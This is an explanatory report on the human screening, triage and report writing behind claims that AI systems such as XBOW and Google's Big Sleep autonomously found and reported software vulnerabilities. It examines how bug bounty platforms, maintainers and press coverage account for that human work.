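# Human review behind claims of autonomous vulnerability discovery in bug bounties and open-source projects

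## From a suspected flaw to an accepted report

A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do what a program should prevent, such as reading another person's files or shutting down a server. Security researchers look for such flaws and report them to whoever can repair the program. AI systems now do much of this searching. XBOW, an AI system from a startup of the same name, has led rankings on HackerOne, a platform where companies pay outsiders for reports. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, says it had reported 5,087 findings to 680 open-source projects by 2 November 2026. Companies and journalists often call this work "autonomous", but turning a suspected flaw into a report that an outsider accepts takes a good deal of checking and writing, and people may do most of that or none.

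### One candidate, seven steps

In an invented example, a small open-source program lets businesses post invoices online, where their customers log in to read them. An AI system analyzes the source code and warns that the invoice page checks whether the visitor has logged in, but not whether the invoice belongs to that visitor. If the warning is correct, any customer can read every other customer's invoices.

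A *candidate* is a suspected vulnerability as the AI system outputs it, before any person has checked it. Its full history, from before the search to after the repair, has seven steps.

1. *Choosing the target.* Someone picks the invoicing program out of thousands of others, settles on a version and perhaps gives the system a test account.
2. *Searching.* The system reads code, or sends requests to a running copy of the program, and outputs candidates.
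3. *Automatic check.* A program or a second model tests the candidate without a person. A script might set up a private copy with two customers and see whether one of them receives the other's invoice.
4. *Human screening.* A person on the submitter's side checks the candidate before any report goes out. She repeats the test, reads the documentation to see whether the developers wanted customers to share invoices, and searches older reports for the same flaw. If she drops the candidate, nobody outside learns that it existed.
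5. *Writing the report.* A person or the system explains the flaw to people who have never heard of it.
6. *The recipient's verdict.* Those responsible for the program, or a platform's staff on their behalf, accept the report or turn it down.
7. *The fix.* Somebody adds the missing check, and users install the new version.

*Triage* is the specialist term for deciding whether a finding is real, new, in scope and serious. It can happen during human screening and again during the recipient's verdict, so "human triage" could mean work by the screeners, the recipient or both. If a system skips human screening and sends its output straight to the recipient, the recipient makes the first human check.

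### When a bug is a vulnerability

A *bug* is any mistake that makes a program behave differently from what its developers intended, for example by printing the wrong date on an invoice. A *vulnerability* must also have a security effect. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program keeps a public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, and include conditions that allow a breach of "an explicit or implicit security policy". Behaviour without a security impact should not count as a vulnerability.

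An automatic check can establish that one customer receives another's invoice, but whether this violates the policy depends on what the developers promised. If the program serves the departments of a single firm, and the developers state in the manual that all departments can see all invoices, there is no vulnerability.

*Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a real case of this kind. Mythos, one of Anthropic's Claude models, had listed five supposed vulnerabilities in curl, a widely used open-source program for transferring data. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, and his security team spent several hours investigating the list and accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. Three of the others described shortcomings that curl's documentation already stated, and the team judged the remaining one "just a bug".

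### Telling the people who can repair it

For the invoicing program, the recipient is a *maintainer*, a person who controls what enters an open-source project's code and answers reports about it. One or two people develop the majority of open-source projects, according to the Open Source Security Foundation's *Guidance for Security Researchers to Coordinate Vulnerability Disclosures*, and many maintainers are volunteers. Such a small project may have no equipment for validating a security report. Checking candidates that the submitter has not screened can take up maintainers' free evenings.

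A *vulnerability disclosure programme* gives outsiders a way to report flaws and a set of rules to follow, usually without payment. A *bug bounty programme* does the same and pays. It often has a *scope*, a list of the products and kinds of flaw its owner accepts reports about.

Under *coordinated disclosure*, the usual practice, the reporter tells the maintainer privately, the maintainer prepares a fix, and the details become public once users can protect themselves. As an exception, GitHub's *Coordinated disclosure of security vulnerabilities* allows a reporter to go public after a time if the maintainers do not answer or if they ask for too long a delay.

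The report has to let a stranger reproduce the flaw. OpenSSF lists its contents as including the affected versions, the responsible lines of code, the root cause, what an attacker could gain, an estimate of the severity and, if possible, a fix. Preparing this takes substantial work, and anyone claiming autonomy should say whether a person or the system did it. Maintainers may revise the severity estimate because they know their code better.

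Many open-source projects keep their code on GitHub, which has a form for reporting vulnerabilities privately. If the maintainers accept a report, it becomes a draft *security advisory*, according to GitHub's *Privately report vulnerabilities to repository maintainers* (2022). The maintainers can work on the fix in private and then publish the advisory, which has its own GHSA identifier.

The flaw may also receive a *CVE record*, a numbered entry in the CVE Program's catalogue. The programme authorises many organisations to assign numbers, including software suppliers, open-source projects, bug bounty platforms and research groups. The organisation whose remit best covers the flaw, often the supplier, has the first right to decide whether to assign a number.

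A CVE number is weaker evidence than it may seem. The CVE Program asks for "reasonable evidence" of a vulnerability, but an organisation that cannot decide after an honest effort should still assign a number. It can later reject the record or mark it as disputed. A research group may assign numbers to flaws its own staff discovered if no other organisation covers the product, so it helps to check who assigned the number. Adding up identifiers can also overcount flaws, because one finding may have both a CVE record and a GitHub advisory, as Anthropic notes beside its own totals.

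### Verdicts and points on HackerOne

HackerOne records the verdict as a *report state*. In a "managed" programme, the platform's own analysts first filter out reports that need no action, according to HackerOne's *The View from the Other Side*. The company receiving the reports then reviews the rest. The software company GitLab tells its staff to "trust but verify" the first validation. Under GitLab's *HackerOne Process*, they also identify duplicates and out-of-scope reports and rate the severity before marking a report as triaged. Recipients can also use HackerOne's AI-assisted validation and duplicate detection.

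The definitions below come from HackerOne's *Report States* and the points from HackerOne's *Reputation*.

| State | Meaning | Points for the reporter |
|---|---|---|
| Triaged | The recipient has validated the report and passed it on for repair | +7, lost again if the report closes as anything but resolved |
| Resolved | The recipient has dealt with the flaw | The +7 stays |
| Duplicate | Someone has already reported the flaw, or the recipient knew of it | +2, 0 or −5, depending on the fate of the original report and whether it was public |
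| Informative | The information is valid but requires no action | 0 |
| Not applicable | The report contains no valid, reproducible issue and shows no security effect | −5 |
| Spam | The report describes no legitimate vulnerability, and may be incomprehensible or abusive | −10 |

A bounty adds another 10 to 50 points, depending on how it compares with the programme's average. According to HackerOne's *Leaderboards*, the main ranking orders reporters by reputation, the running total of all these points.

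Volume can therefore outweigh severity. Twenty resolved reports with bounties in the lowest band earn 340 points (20 × 17), while five in the highest band earn 285 (5 × 57). HackerOne also calculates the average points per bounty on a scale from 0 to 50, which its *Signal & Impact* calls Impact. This average does not rise with volume. CyberScoop's *Is XBOW’s success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?* reports that XBOW stood at around 17, apparently on this scale, while it led the US ranking.

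The points also reward human screening. Suppose a system outputs 100 candidates, and 50 of them are real and new. If its owners submit everything and the recipients close the bad half as not applicable, the account gains 100 points (50 × 7 − 50 × 5), not counting points for bounties. If people remove the bad half first, the account gains 350, although the AI system has done the same work. HackerOne also limits how many reports an account may submit when its reputation drops, which gives owners another reason to screen. A reporter who spots a mistake before triage can close the report without losing points.

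According to HackerOne's *Researcher Business Accounts*, the platform now lets users rank companies separately from individuals, partly to make AI-enabled participation more visible, but it has no separate registration for AI agents. Each rank belongs to an account, which may be run by any mix of people and software.

### Autonomous at one step and not at the next

Oege de Moor, XBOW's founder, told CyberScoop that XBOW was "a completely autonomous system" and added that somebody has to decide what to point it at. People also validated its findings at the end, which HackerOne requires for AI bug bounty reports. Casey Ellis, founder of Bugcrowd, another bug bounty platform, described the workflow as "autonomous within the scope you set for it". These statements are consistent if "autonomous" describes only the search, which on de Moor's account ran by itself, while people helped choose the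 target and screen the findings.

The same applies to the invoice page. Suppose the system searches the code overnight with nobody watching, and a reviewer spends the next morning confirming the missing check and writing it up. It is then fair to say that the system found the flaw autonomously, but false to say that it autonomously found and reported the flaw. If an engineer instead steers the search file by file and a script then submits every candidate unread, only the reporting is autonomous.

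### Four meanings of "false positive"

How often a system is wrong depends on what counts as wrong, and people use "false positive" for four different situations.

- *No such flaw exists.* The invoicing program does check who owns an invoice, in shared code that handles every request, and the system missed it. Behaviour that the documentation announces belongs here too, as with three of the five curl candidates.
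- *A real bug has no security effect.* The check is missing, but only on a page that displays an empty form.
- *The flaw is already known.* Another researcher reported the missing check last month, which makes the new report a duplicate.
- *The flaw lies outside the scope.* The check is missing from a demonstration version that the programme's rules exclude.

Strictly, a false positive is a candidate that turns out not to be a vulnerability. Duplicates and flaws excluded by the programme's rules are not false positives, because the flaws are real. Plain bugs are harder to classify, because they are real defects but not vulnerabilities. In another post Stenberg gives curl's verdict on 45 reported findings: five vulnerabilities, 36 plain bugs, three that were not bugs, and one that was completely wrong and whose advice would have introduced the weakness it warned about. The false-positive rate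 is 9% (4 in 45) if plain bugs are left out and 89% (40 in 45) if they are counted. A false-positive rate therefore means very little unless its author states whether it counts plain bugs.

Organisations differ on which findings count as true positives. HackerOne's *Core Ineligible Findings* includes real behaviour without demonstrated harm, such as an error message that reveals a software version, among the "most common false positives". Anthropic is more inclusive, counting as true positives even flaws that someone had already reported and bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix.

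Report states do not establish whether a flaw was real either. On HackerOne, *Informative* can mean an accepted risk, a known issue or a submission outside the scope. Salesforce's *Achieve Success with Your Vulnerability Report* uses the same word for submissions with no security impact, while Intigriti's *Submission states & close reasons* lists a separate label for reports outside the scope. The number of informative reports in an account's history therefore does not show how many of the flaws were real.

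All of these verdicts concern submitted reports. If a reviewer discards a candidate before submission, the submitter loses no points and the candidate receives no advisory or CVE number, so it does not appear in the public record. Anyone judging a claim of autonomous discovery therefore needs the submitter to disclose what people did between the system's output and the submission, and how many candidates they discarded.

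## Finding out what people did: XBOW on HackerOne and Google's Big Sleep

Companies rarely publish a full account of who did what, but their announcements usually contain part of one. A reader can go through an announcement sentence by sentence and assign each piece of work to one of the seven steps, from choosing the target to the fix. What was done and who did it matter more here than the word "autonomous". Phrases such as "our team reviewed" or "manual curation" indicate human work, and interviews and platform rules can fill some of the gaps. If no source covers a step, the correct entry is "undisclosed", because people may have done all, some or none of it.

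XBOW and Google's Big Sleep make good cases to practise on. Both companies disclosed human screening right beside their claims of autonomy.

### XBOW's announcement, step by step

XBOW reached first place in HackerOne's US ranking in June 2025. The company's post *The Road to Top 1* calls its system a "fully autonomous" penetration tester that "requires no human input". A penetration tester attacks a client's systems, with permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do. The post also describes work done by people.

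People helped to choose XBOW's targets. HackerOne hosts hundreds of thousands of potential targets, far more than a startup has the resources to test, so XBOW built software to pick the promising ones. It used language models to read the scopes and rules of the bug bounty programmes, with "some manual curation" because the texts were not always machine-readable. The software then scored websites on signs such as login forms and underlying technology, and grouped near-identical sites to avoid duplicate tests. The process made mistakes, and one programme expelled XBOW because its rules did not allow "automatic scanners".

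On the company's account, the system then searched by itself, and automatic checks that XBOW calls validators tested what it found.

XBOW submitted nearly 1,060 reports. The company writes that "All findings were fully automated", but adds in the same sentence that its security team reviewed them before submission "to comply with HackerOne's policy on automated tools". It also mentions the privilege of waking up each morning to review new exploits, so the review seems to have been a daily routine. The company does not state how many candidates the team dropped, how long a review took or whether the reviewers rewrote anything.

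XBOW's staff also withdrew reports after submission. Of the reports sent, 36 were closed as not applicable, most of them by XBOW's own team, so people withdrew at least 19 reports that they had earlier let through.

The claim that XBOW "requires no human input" is false for its HackerOne operation as a whole, but it can be true of a single run against a target that somebody has already chosen. XBOW's founder, Oege de Moor, described such a run to CyberScoop. Someone gives the system a web address, perhaps with login credentials and some settings, and then, he said, "off it goes and it reports a bunch of exploits."

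He also said that people work on the system between runs. Each task has a time budget, and if the system needs more than 100 attempts, the company takes this as a sign that its engineers should adjust the model. Nobody has to steer an individual run, but the next run benefits from what people learned from the last one.

In a June 2025 Hacker News thread, *XBOW, an autonomous penetration tester, has reached the top spot on HackerOne*, programmers argued over how much such work should count. One user objected that people had filtered both the input and the output. A developer of a competing open-source tool went further, arguing that people design the system and its prompts, build its attack tools and guide its decisions. Another user replied that the same people had not topped the ranking before they had the AI.

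Both have a point because they answer different questions. The reply is good evidence that the system contributed a great deal, but not that it did the work alone. Counting all engineering as human input would go too far, because every program has authors and nothing could then be called autonomous. For a particular batch of findings, it is more useful to ask what people did to those findings and to the runs that produced them.

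### What HackerOne requires a person to do

XBOW gave HackerOne's public policy as the reason for its review. HackerOne formally admitted AI systems that look for vulnerabilities, which it calls "hackbots", in February 2025. *Welcome, Hackbots*, by HackerOne co-founder Michiel Prins, sets out the conditions. Hackbots must follow each programme's rules and must not work "in a fully autonomous manner—yet". Their operators are responsible for the hackbots' actions and may collect the bounties. Human experts must "investigate, validate, and confirm all potential vulnerabilities" before any submission.

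The current rule, in HackerOne's *Code of Conduct*, is almost the same but omits the word "yet". Report volume more than doubled after new AI models and tools came out in February 2026, according to *Navigating the AI Wave* by Tony Lee (2026), the platform's head of operations, and HackerOne added to its code in response. Whoever submits a report now answers for its quality, even if a tool wrote the first draft. Users must check all AI output for accuracy and completeness, and supply reproducible proof. Anyone who submits low-quality or unverified reports on a large scale gets a final warning for the first offence, a 12-month ban for the second and a permanent ban for the third.

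The rule therefore requires a person to screen every candidate that the operator submits, but not to search for the flaw or write the report from scratch. The operator decides how thorough the check is, so one reviewer may repeat the whole attack by hand while another watches the system's proof run once and considers the flaw confirmed. The operator also doesn't have to disclose how many candidates the reviewers rejected.

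If a company announces that its AI system reported flaws on HackerOne with no person involved, either the announcement is wrong or the company broke HackerOne's rules. If the company doesn't mention screening but followed the rules, a reader can assume that a person did some.

Prins's February 2025 article quotes XBOW as having submitted 65 reports since September, all before HackerOne published its conditions. If those reports are among the 1,060 that the security team reviewed, the published rule cannot be the only reason for the review. HackerOne may have asked for it informally, or XBOW may have wanted it anyway, since HackerOne deducts points for invalid reports.

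HackerOne, by contrast, has automated more of its handling of incoming reports. In an update from November 2026, Lee writes that AI agents handle close to half of them. The agents close clear cases of spam, duplicates, and informative or not applicable reports, and a person reviews a closed report if the researcher comments. A report's closure is therefore no longer proof that a person read it. Lee's timeline also labels January 2026 a "human-only submission era", although XBOW had led the US ranking seven months earlier. Either the label is loose or Lee counts a report as a human submission if a person has confirmed it.

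### What first place measured

XBOW submitted a large number of findings on HackerOne. Prins told CyberScoop that such tools "excel in volume" but do not yet excel in business impact. For example, he said, they miss workflow loopholes that let an attacker do something the designers never intended. Recognising such a loophole requires understanding what the application is for and how the business uses it. Amélie Koran, who has worked on security for Walmart and the US federal government, called XBOW's findings "surface material".

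De Moor disagreed, and XBOW's figures partly support him. Programme owners rated 296 of the 885 vulnerabilities from the preceding 90 days as high or critical. But a technical severity rating is not quite the same as business impact, so Prins may still be right.

The kind of flaw also affects how much work is left for a reviewer. In HackerOne's *Hacking in the Age of AI*, Prins says that hackbots do well on "deterministic" issues, in which a given input produces a predictable output. Casey Ellis of Bugcrowd similarly told CyberScoop that these flaws are easy to test for and to confirm with a program. A reviewer may have little to add to a clean demonstration of such a flaw, but would have far more to decide about a workflow loophole.

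Other users complained about having to compete with a company. In *What We've Learned from 5 Months of Hackbot Activity*, Prins announced that HackerOne would split the ranking, and HackerOne did so on 5 August 2025. He told CyberScoop that HackerOne made the split because XBOW had several people and venture capital behind it, not because it used AI, which plenty of individual hackers use too.

The split therefore doesn't show how autonomous the work behind an account was. Since 11 May 2026, HackerOne's *Commercial Community Member (CCM) Terms and Conditions* (2026) have required companies to use labelled accounts, to name the people with access if HackerOne asks, and to get written permission before using HackerOne's name in a press release. None of these rules requires them to publish what their staff did.

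In later statements, XBOW made bolder claims and said less about its reviewers. On 18 August 2025 Nico Waisman (2025), the company's head of security, announced in *XBOW on HackerOne* that the system had taken first place in the global ranking for the second quarter. He wrote that this proved "an AI can indeed perform at the highest level of security research". He praised the team that built the system and described how feedback from HackerOne had pushed them to reduce false positives. He did not mention that people had screened the submissions, which the company had disclosed eight weeks earlier. He wrote that XBOW would stop trying to climb the ranking now that its question had been "decisively answered".

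The companies on HackerOne judged reports that had already passed a human check, so their verdicts are evidence about the system and its reviewers together. The rank alone therefore does not support the conclusion. To credit the verdicts to the system, one has to know how much the reviewers changed.

In March 2026 XBOW (2026) announced an investment of $120 million, which valued the company at over $1 billion. De Moor again cited the HackerOne ranking, this time as proof that AI can "think like a hacker". The company also claimed to have proved that autonomous systems can work safely in live production environments, and mentioned a "low false-positive rate" without giving a figure. It presented people in the announcement as teachers, saying that some of the world's best hackers help to train the system.

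These claims concern a product that customers run on their own software, where HackerOne's rule does not apply. According to SecurityWeek, the system explores and validates, leaving security experts free for "investigation, judgment, and remediation". The product may well work without a reviewer from XBOW, but the 2025 ranking does not show whether it does, because a reviewer from XBOW checked every report behind that ranking.

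### Big Sleep's 20 vulnerabilities

Big Sleep is an AI agent developed by Google DeepMind and Project Zero, a team of security researchers at Google. In August 2025, Google announced that it had reported 20 vulnerabilities found with Big Sleep, mostly in open-source software such as the video library FFmpeg and the image editor ImageMagick. Google spokesperson Kimberly Samra gave the fullest statement about how people and the agent divided the work, in a TechCrunch article quoted in Slashdot's *Google Says Its AI-Based Bug Hunter Found 20 Security Vulnerabilities*. She said that Google involved a human expert before it reported anything, but that the agent had found and reproduced each vulnerability "without human intervention".

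Samra said that the agent "found" and "reproduced" each vulnerability, which covers the search and the automatic check, and that an expert did the human screening. She did not say who chose the projects in which the 20 vulnerabilities were found or who wrote the reports. "Each vulnerability" refers only to the 20 that Google reported, so the agent could have found and reproduced all of them unaided while also producing many bad candidates that the expert rejected.

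In 2024 Google Project Zero published a much more detailed account of an earlier find, Big Sleep's first real-world vulnerability, which was in the database engine SQLite. (TechCrunch was therefore mistaken when it described the 20 flaws of 2025 as Big Sleep's first.) The researchers chose SQLite because another team had recently found a flaw there during a competition. They collected recent changes to its code and removed the trivial ones by hand. They then adjusted the prompt to give the agent a change and its description, and asked it to look for related problems that the developers might have missed.

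From there the agent worked alone. It formed a theory, read the relevant code and tried a test. The test failed because a component was missing, so the agent wrote a different test, which eventually crashed the program. The researchers described the agent's closing summary as "almost ready to report directly". They reported the flaw to SQLite's developers, who fixed it the same day.

A reader can reconstruct most of the steps from this. People chose the target and prepared the material, the agent searched for and reproduced the flaw, and people sent the report. But the researchers refer to "this successful run" without saying how many runs failed or ended in a wrong answer. Google may also have prepared the 2025 batch differently. Big Sleep was using Gemini 1.5 Pro when it found the SQLite flaw, and Google may have automated the preparation since.

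### How the expert disappeared

Press reports changed the Big Sleep claim slightly. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security, had written that "we have reported the first 20 vulnerabilities" discovered using the system, meaning that people did the reporting. TechCrunch wrote in its summary that Big Sleep itself "found and reported" the flaws, although the article later mentions the expert and quotes Samra in full. In its headline, Slashdot credited the AI system only with finding them, which is correct but omits the expert's involvement.

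TechRadar's *Google's new AI-powered bug hunting tool finds major issues* attributes to Google the stronger claim that AI can autonomously uncover *and report* vulnerabilities, and can do so more effectively than human security workers. Samra had claimed autonomy only for finding and reproducing vulnerabilities, not for reporting them, and her statement did not compare AI with people.

TechRadar mentions the expert but places the review "before making reports public", whereas Samra had placed it before reporting. Maintainers receive a report before the public does, so in TechRadar's version they could have received candidates that nobody had checked.

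CSO Online repeated XBOW's claim of autonomy without attributing it to the company. In a report quoted in Slashdot's *XBOW's AI-Powered Pentester Grabs Top Rank on HackerOne*, the journalist calls the system "fully autonomous" and writes that it "requires no human input". The journalist credits XBOW's creators only with the next phrase, about the system working much like a human tester, so the company's claim about its own product reads like an established fact.

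In both cases the original statement was more accurate than the coverage. It helps to trace a claim back to the longest statement the company made and check which verbs "autonomously" modifies.

### Big Sleep in 2026

By 2026 Google had built Big Sleep into the development of Chrome. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) reports that Big Sleep and a related tool, CodeMender, run every 24 hours and examine all changes to Chrome's code. In May these checks stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities from reaching users.

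Google has also automated much of Chrome's triage. Triaging a report used to take five to 30 minutes or more, mostly of an expert's time. Now software filters out spam and duplicates, tries to reproduce the flaw, rates its severity and assigns it to a human owner. AI agents draft fixes for most vulnerabilities, and developers review the fixes and can correct the severity ratings. A report can therefore get quite far through the process before a person looks at it.

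Google's post does not say whether a human expert still checks Big Sleep's reports to other projects, and what it says about Chrome does not show whether one does. Inside Chrome, a wrong candidate wastes the time of Google's own developers rather than that of outside maintainers, such as FFmpeg's.

### Was the review only a formality?

XBOW's phrase "to comply with HackerOne's policy" suggests a defence of the word "autonomous". The defence would be that the system had already done the whole job and staff looked at the results only because HackerOne required it.

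But the reason for a review doesn't determine its effect. The defence works only if the reviewers removed almost nothing, and XBOW's announcement doesn't establish whether that was so. If they dropped 10 candidates and submitted 1,060, they removed about 1% of the system's output, and HackerOne would have received nearly the same reports without them. If they dropped 1,000, they removed almost half, and the system's record would have looked very different without them.

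The defence holds only if reviewers removed few candidates and also left the reports largely unchanged. Reviewers can let every candidate through and still correct the severity, repair a demonstration or rewrite an explanation that no recipient would have understood.

Some evidence supports XBOW. An XBOW employee posting as moyix wrote on Hacker News that every report came with executable proof of the flaw, which a language model cannot fake. Many of the flaws were also easy for programs to confirm. The false-positive rate de Moor reported, 0 to 10% depending on the type of flaw, would also fit a light review, although it is unclear whether he meant the rate before or after staff screened the candidates.

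However, a working demonstration cannot show that a flaw is new or that the programme's rules cover it. The review HackerOne requires is also more than a formality, since an expert who has to confirm every vulnerability must drop those she cannot confirm. XBOW's staff also closed some reports after submission, which shows that the output still needed some human correction.

Google has a weaker case for calling the review a formality, because Samra said the expert was there "to ensure high quality and actionable reports". Google evidently expected the check to make a difference. It may have affected the clarity of the reports more than their number, but Samra did not say.

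Readers noticed the gap at the time. One Hacker News user asked how many findings XBOW's team had reviewed to arrive at about 1,000 submissions, and what percentage had turned out to be real. A Slashdot commenter made the same point about Big Sleep with an invented figure, writing that among 10,000 bad reports, 20 are bound to be legitimate. Neither XBOW's announcement nor Samra's statement gives the number of findings reviewed, and only the companies could have counted the ones their reviewers dropped.

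A company that wants credit for full autonomy has to publish that number, because without it nobody can tell whether the reviews were a formality.

The table sets out the seven steps for the two announcements of 2025. "Both" means that people and software shared the step.

| Step | XBOW on HackerOne | Big Sleep's 20 vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the target | Both: staff helped to interpret the programmes' rules, and software scored the targets | Undisclosed |
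| Searching | Machine, according to XBOW | Machine, according to Google |
| Automatic check | Machine: validators tested the candidates | Machine: the agent reproduced each flaw |
| Human screening | Human: the security team reviewed every submission; number dropped undisclosed | Human: an expert checked before reporting; number dropped undisclosed |
| Writing the report | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
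| The recipient's verdict | Human, according to XBOW: the companies verified the reports themselves | Undisclosed |
| The fix | Undisclosed | Undisclosed: the flaws still awaited repair at the time of the announcement |

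## What human reviewers do, before or after a report is sent

Neither XBOW nor Google described what its reviewers did with each finding, so the review could have been anything from a brief look at a demonstration to several days of work.

Getting from a candidate vulnerability to a repaired program takes eight tasks. A submitter's staff can do most of them before sending a report, as people at GitHub, Microsoft and the security firm Trail of Bits have done. If they don't, the maintainers have to, as has happened at curl and at OpenSSL, which makes widely used software for encrypting internet connections.

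### Eight tasks

The table shows how the tasks apply to the invoicing program with the missing ownership check. A *threat model* describes what a program should protect and against whom.

| Task | Question about the invoicing program | Effect on the findings |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the flaw | Does one customer really receive another's invoice? | Removes candidates, and adds evidence if the reviewer writes a new test |
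| Look for duplicates | Has someone already reported the missing check? | Only removes |
| Decide whether an attacker can reach the code | Can a customer's request get as far as the faulty page? | Only removes |
| Compare with the threat model | Did the developers intend to keep customers apart? | Only removes |
| Rate the severity | How much harm could the leaked invoices do? | Removes minor flaws, and corrects the ratings of others |
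| Write the report | What does a stranger need to know to repeat the test? | Adds an explanation |
| Answer questions | Why does the test fail on the maintainer's computer? | Adds information |
| Help with the fix | Will the new check lock out the accountants, who need every invoice? | Adds code and tests |

Human reviewers add to reports as well as removing candidates, so an outsider can't tell from the number removed how much of the remaining reports the system produced itself.

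### Tasks that remove candidates

Trying to reproduce a flaw exposes the crudest errors, but someone has to take the time to do it. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, examines a report to curl that attributed the flaw to a function that did not exist, described a crash that did not happen, and included invented output from a debugger, a tool for inspecting a running program.

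A test can also succeed on a bug that no outsider can exploit. Suppose a script calls the invoicing program's display function directly and receives another customer's invoice. In real use, every request first passes through a gateway that checks whether the invoice belongs to the customer, so an outsider can't trigger the bug. The reviewer therefore has to trace whether a request from outside can reach the faulty code and trigger the bug.

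Kevin Stubbings of GitHub Security Lab, a research team that looks for flaws in open-source software, used AI to find and report more than 20 vulnerabilities in Android apps. According to Help Net Security's *GitHub’s AI agent found 24 Android app vulnerabilities*, the model sometimes missed a condition that would stop an attack that seemed to work. For example, an attacker could control a phone's external storage, but the app silently gave priority to its internal storage. Each finding still needs a reviewer who knows mobile apps.

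Rejecting a candidate can take experts longer than confirming it. One reason, according to OpenSSL's account in Infosecurity Magazine, is that a single successful attack proves a flaw is exploitable, whereas ruling it out requires a reviewer to consider every route an attacker might take.

Reviewers check for duplicates. An AI system may report the same flaw several times, perhaps once for each page that uses the faulty function, and software can group many of these. It is harder to find out whether somebody else has already reported the flaw, because the earlier report may still be in the maintainer's inbox, where the submitter can't see it.

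Duplicate reports are more likely when many researchers run the same tools on the same code. In May 2026, Linux founder Linus Torvalds called the Linux kernel's private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" for this reason, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*. The developers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, have also seen another researcher independently find a bug that AI tools had already identified. They plan to release fixes more often instead of collecting them, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). Even a careful submitter will therefore send some duplicates, so a few don't indicate poor screening.

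To compare a candidate with the threat model, the reviewer has to know what the developers intended. Peter Stöckli, also of Security Lab, gives an example in Help Net Security's *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits*. A software library (code that other programs reuse) may contain a function that executes commands on the computer. If that is the library's purpose, the function is working as intended. It is a vulnerability only if the library executes commands as an unintended side effect, and an attacker can exploit it only if data from an untrusted source can reach the function.

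GitHub's agent tries to work out such intentions before it searches for flaws. It lists the program's components, entry points and user actions, and records the purpose of most of them. Stöckli said the researchers don't often discard these results but sometimes add data from other sources. These additions are human input to the search, and a reader who looks only for a final review would miss them.

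At curl, Stenberg has found AI "great at finding bugs" but "still weak at understanding security context". The Apache Software Foundation, an umbrella organisation for open-source projects, has scanned its projects' code for flaws and found few false positives, but it still sends the findings to the people who run each project. According to the foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale*, each project's management committee decides what a finding means for its own code.

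Reviewers use severity ratings partly as a filter. Stubbings's model kept flagging low-severity issues even after he told it not to. Stöckli said that Security Lab's reviewers check whether a bug is real and whether it is worth reporting, and that they generally filter out lower-severity findings. Some of the candidates they discard must therefore be real bugs, so the share of candidates a team discards can be much higher than its system's false-positive rate.

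The filter also affects how severe the published results look. GitHub's *How to scan for vulnerabilities* describes the severity of the reported vulnerabilities as "uniformly high". The researchers may be dropping minor findings, which would make their reports uniformly severe even if the agent produces many trivial ones. The agent may also be better at judging severity in web applications, the subject of that post, than in Stubbings's mobile apps. The reports alone do not show which explanation is right.

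A reviewer can also correct a report's severity rating or change the order in which maintainers should deal with the reports. Apache considers how people use the software, as well as the severity label, when deciding which reports are most urgent. An AI system may be unable to make that judgement from the code alone.

### Tasks that add something

Maintainers have to understand a report before they can act on it. A maintainer of the image editor ImageMagick said this used to take 30 minutes to an hour per report, according to the Taiwanese article *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (商傳媒, 2026). Good writing and a working demonstration can shorten that time.

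Good writing is no longer evidence that a person has checked the content. Stenberg describes recent AI-generated reports as polished and professional but often wrong about security. A reviewer may contribute most by correcting an exaggerated account of the danger. Security Lab includes a *proof of concept*, a demonstration of the flaw and its impact, in each report so that maintainers don't have to rely on the description.

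Stenberg says current AI tools can generate patches, test cases and programs that reproduce a flaw, although he notes that the reports curl receives rarely contain fixes. So one has to ask the submitter whether a reviewer added the proof of concept or only ran it.

Security Lab's researchers usually send reports from their own user accounts to give maintainers a clear point of contact. After sending a report, they answer questions, work on the fix with the maintainers and help test it. A company can describe its screening accurately and still leave out this later work.

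A fix may need only a few changed lines, but these can break compatibility with other programs, slow the software down or introduce a new bug, according to the Czech article *Umělá inteligence ohrožuje lidi, na kterých stojí Linux i další klíčový software* on Centrum.cz. Maintainers disagree about whether fixing the flaw is the slow part. Stenberg writes that assessing a report takes hours to days, while the fix is usually quick once curl's team has confirmed the flaw. A maintainer of Netty, a library for building network software, told GitHub and Microsoft that finding vulnerabilities was no longer the bottleneck and that fixing them was the hard part.

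Netty and curl may have received different kinds of reports. Netty's maintainers were in a pilot in which Microsoft's researchers had already assessed the flaws, so most of the remaining work was repair. At curl, the maintainers usually have to do the assessment too.

Human work can continue after the maintainer publishes an advisory. GitHub's curators check advisories before adding them to its reviewed database, which sends automated alerts to millions of projects. Some checks take a few minutes, but others require curators to identify the affected package, reconstruct the vulnerable versions from the code's history, or resolve discrepancies between the CVE record, the maintainer's note and the code. They use AI tools for research but make every decision themselves, according to Help Net Security's *Vulnerability reports are arriving faster than GitHub can review them* (2026).

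### GitHub Security Lab's 95% fix rate

Security Lab does all eight tasks, at least in part. A researcher validates every report before it goes out, and Stöckli said that the team wants to handle the agent's false positives itself instead of passing them on to maintainers. He reported a fix rate of 95%, which he attributed to the combination of clear demonstrations, personal contact and help with repairs.

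This is good evidence that the lab's reports are useful. But like XBOW's ranking, it reflects the combined work of the agent and its reviewers, and it leaves out the candidates the researchers discarded.

A fix rate also differs from an acceptance rate. A maintainer may accept a report but never find time to fix the bug, or may fix a bug that she doesn't consider a vulnerability. Since Security Lab helps write and test the fixes, its fix rate partly measures that help. Stöckli didn't say how many reports the 95% covers, over what period, or whether all of them came from the AI agent.

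In *How to scan for vulnerabilities*, the lab's researchers explain that they used to lose time on suspected flaws that turned out to be unexploitable. Now that the AI system does much of the searching, they can spend more time verifying results by hand and sending out reports.

### From 9,791 candidates to 99 reports

In November 2026 GitHub and its parent company Microsoft published results from a pilot called Codename MDASH. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, write that the scans produced thousands of raw findings and that the maintainers of six open-source projects privately received 99 checked reports. Centrum.cz puts the number of raw findings at 9,791.

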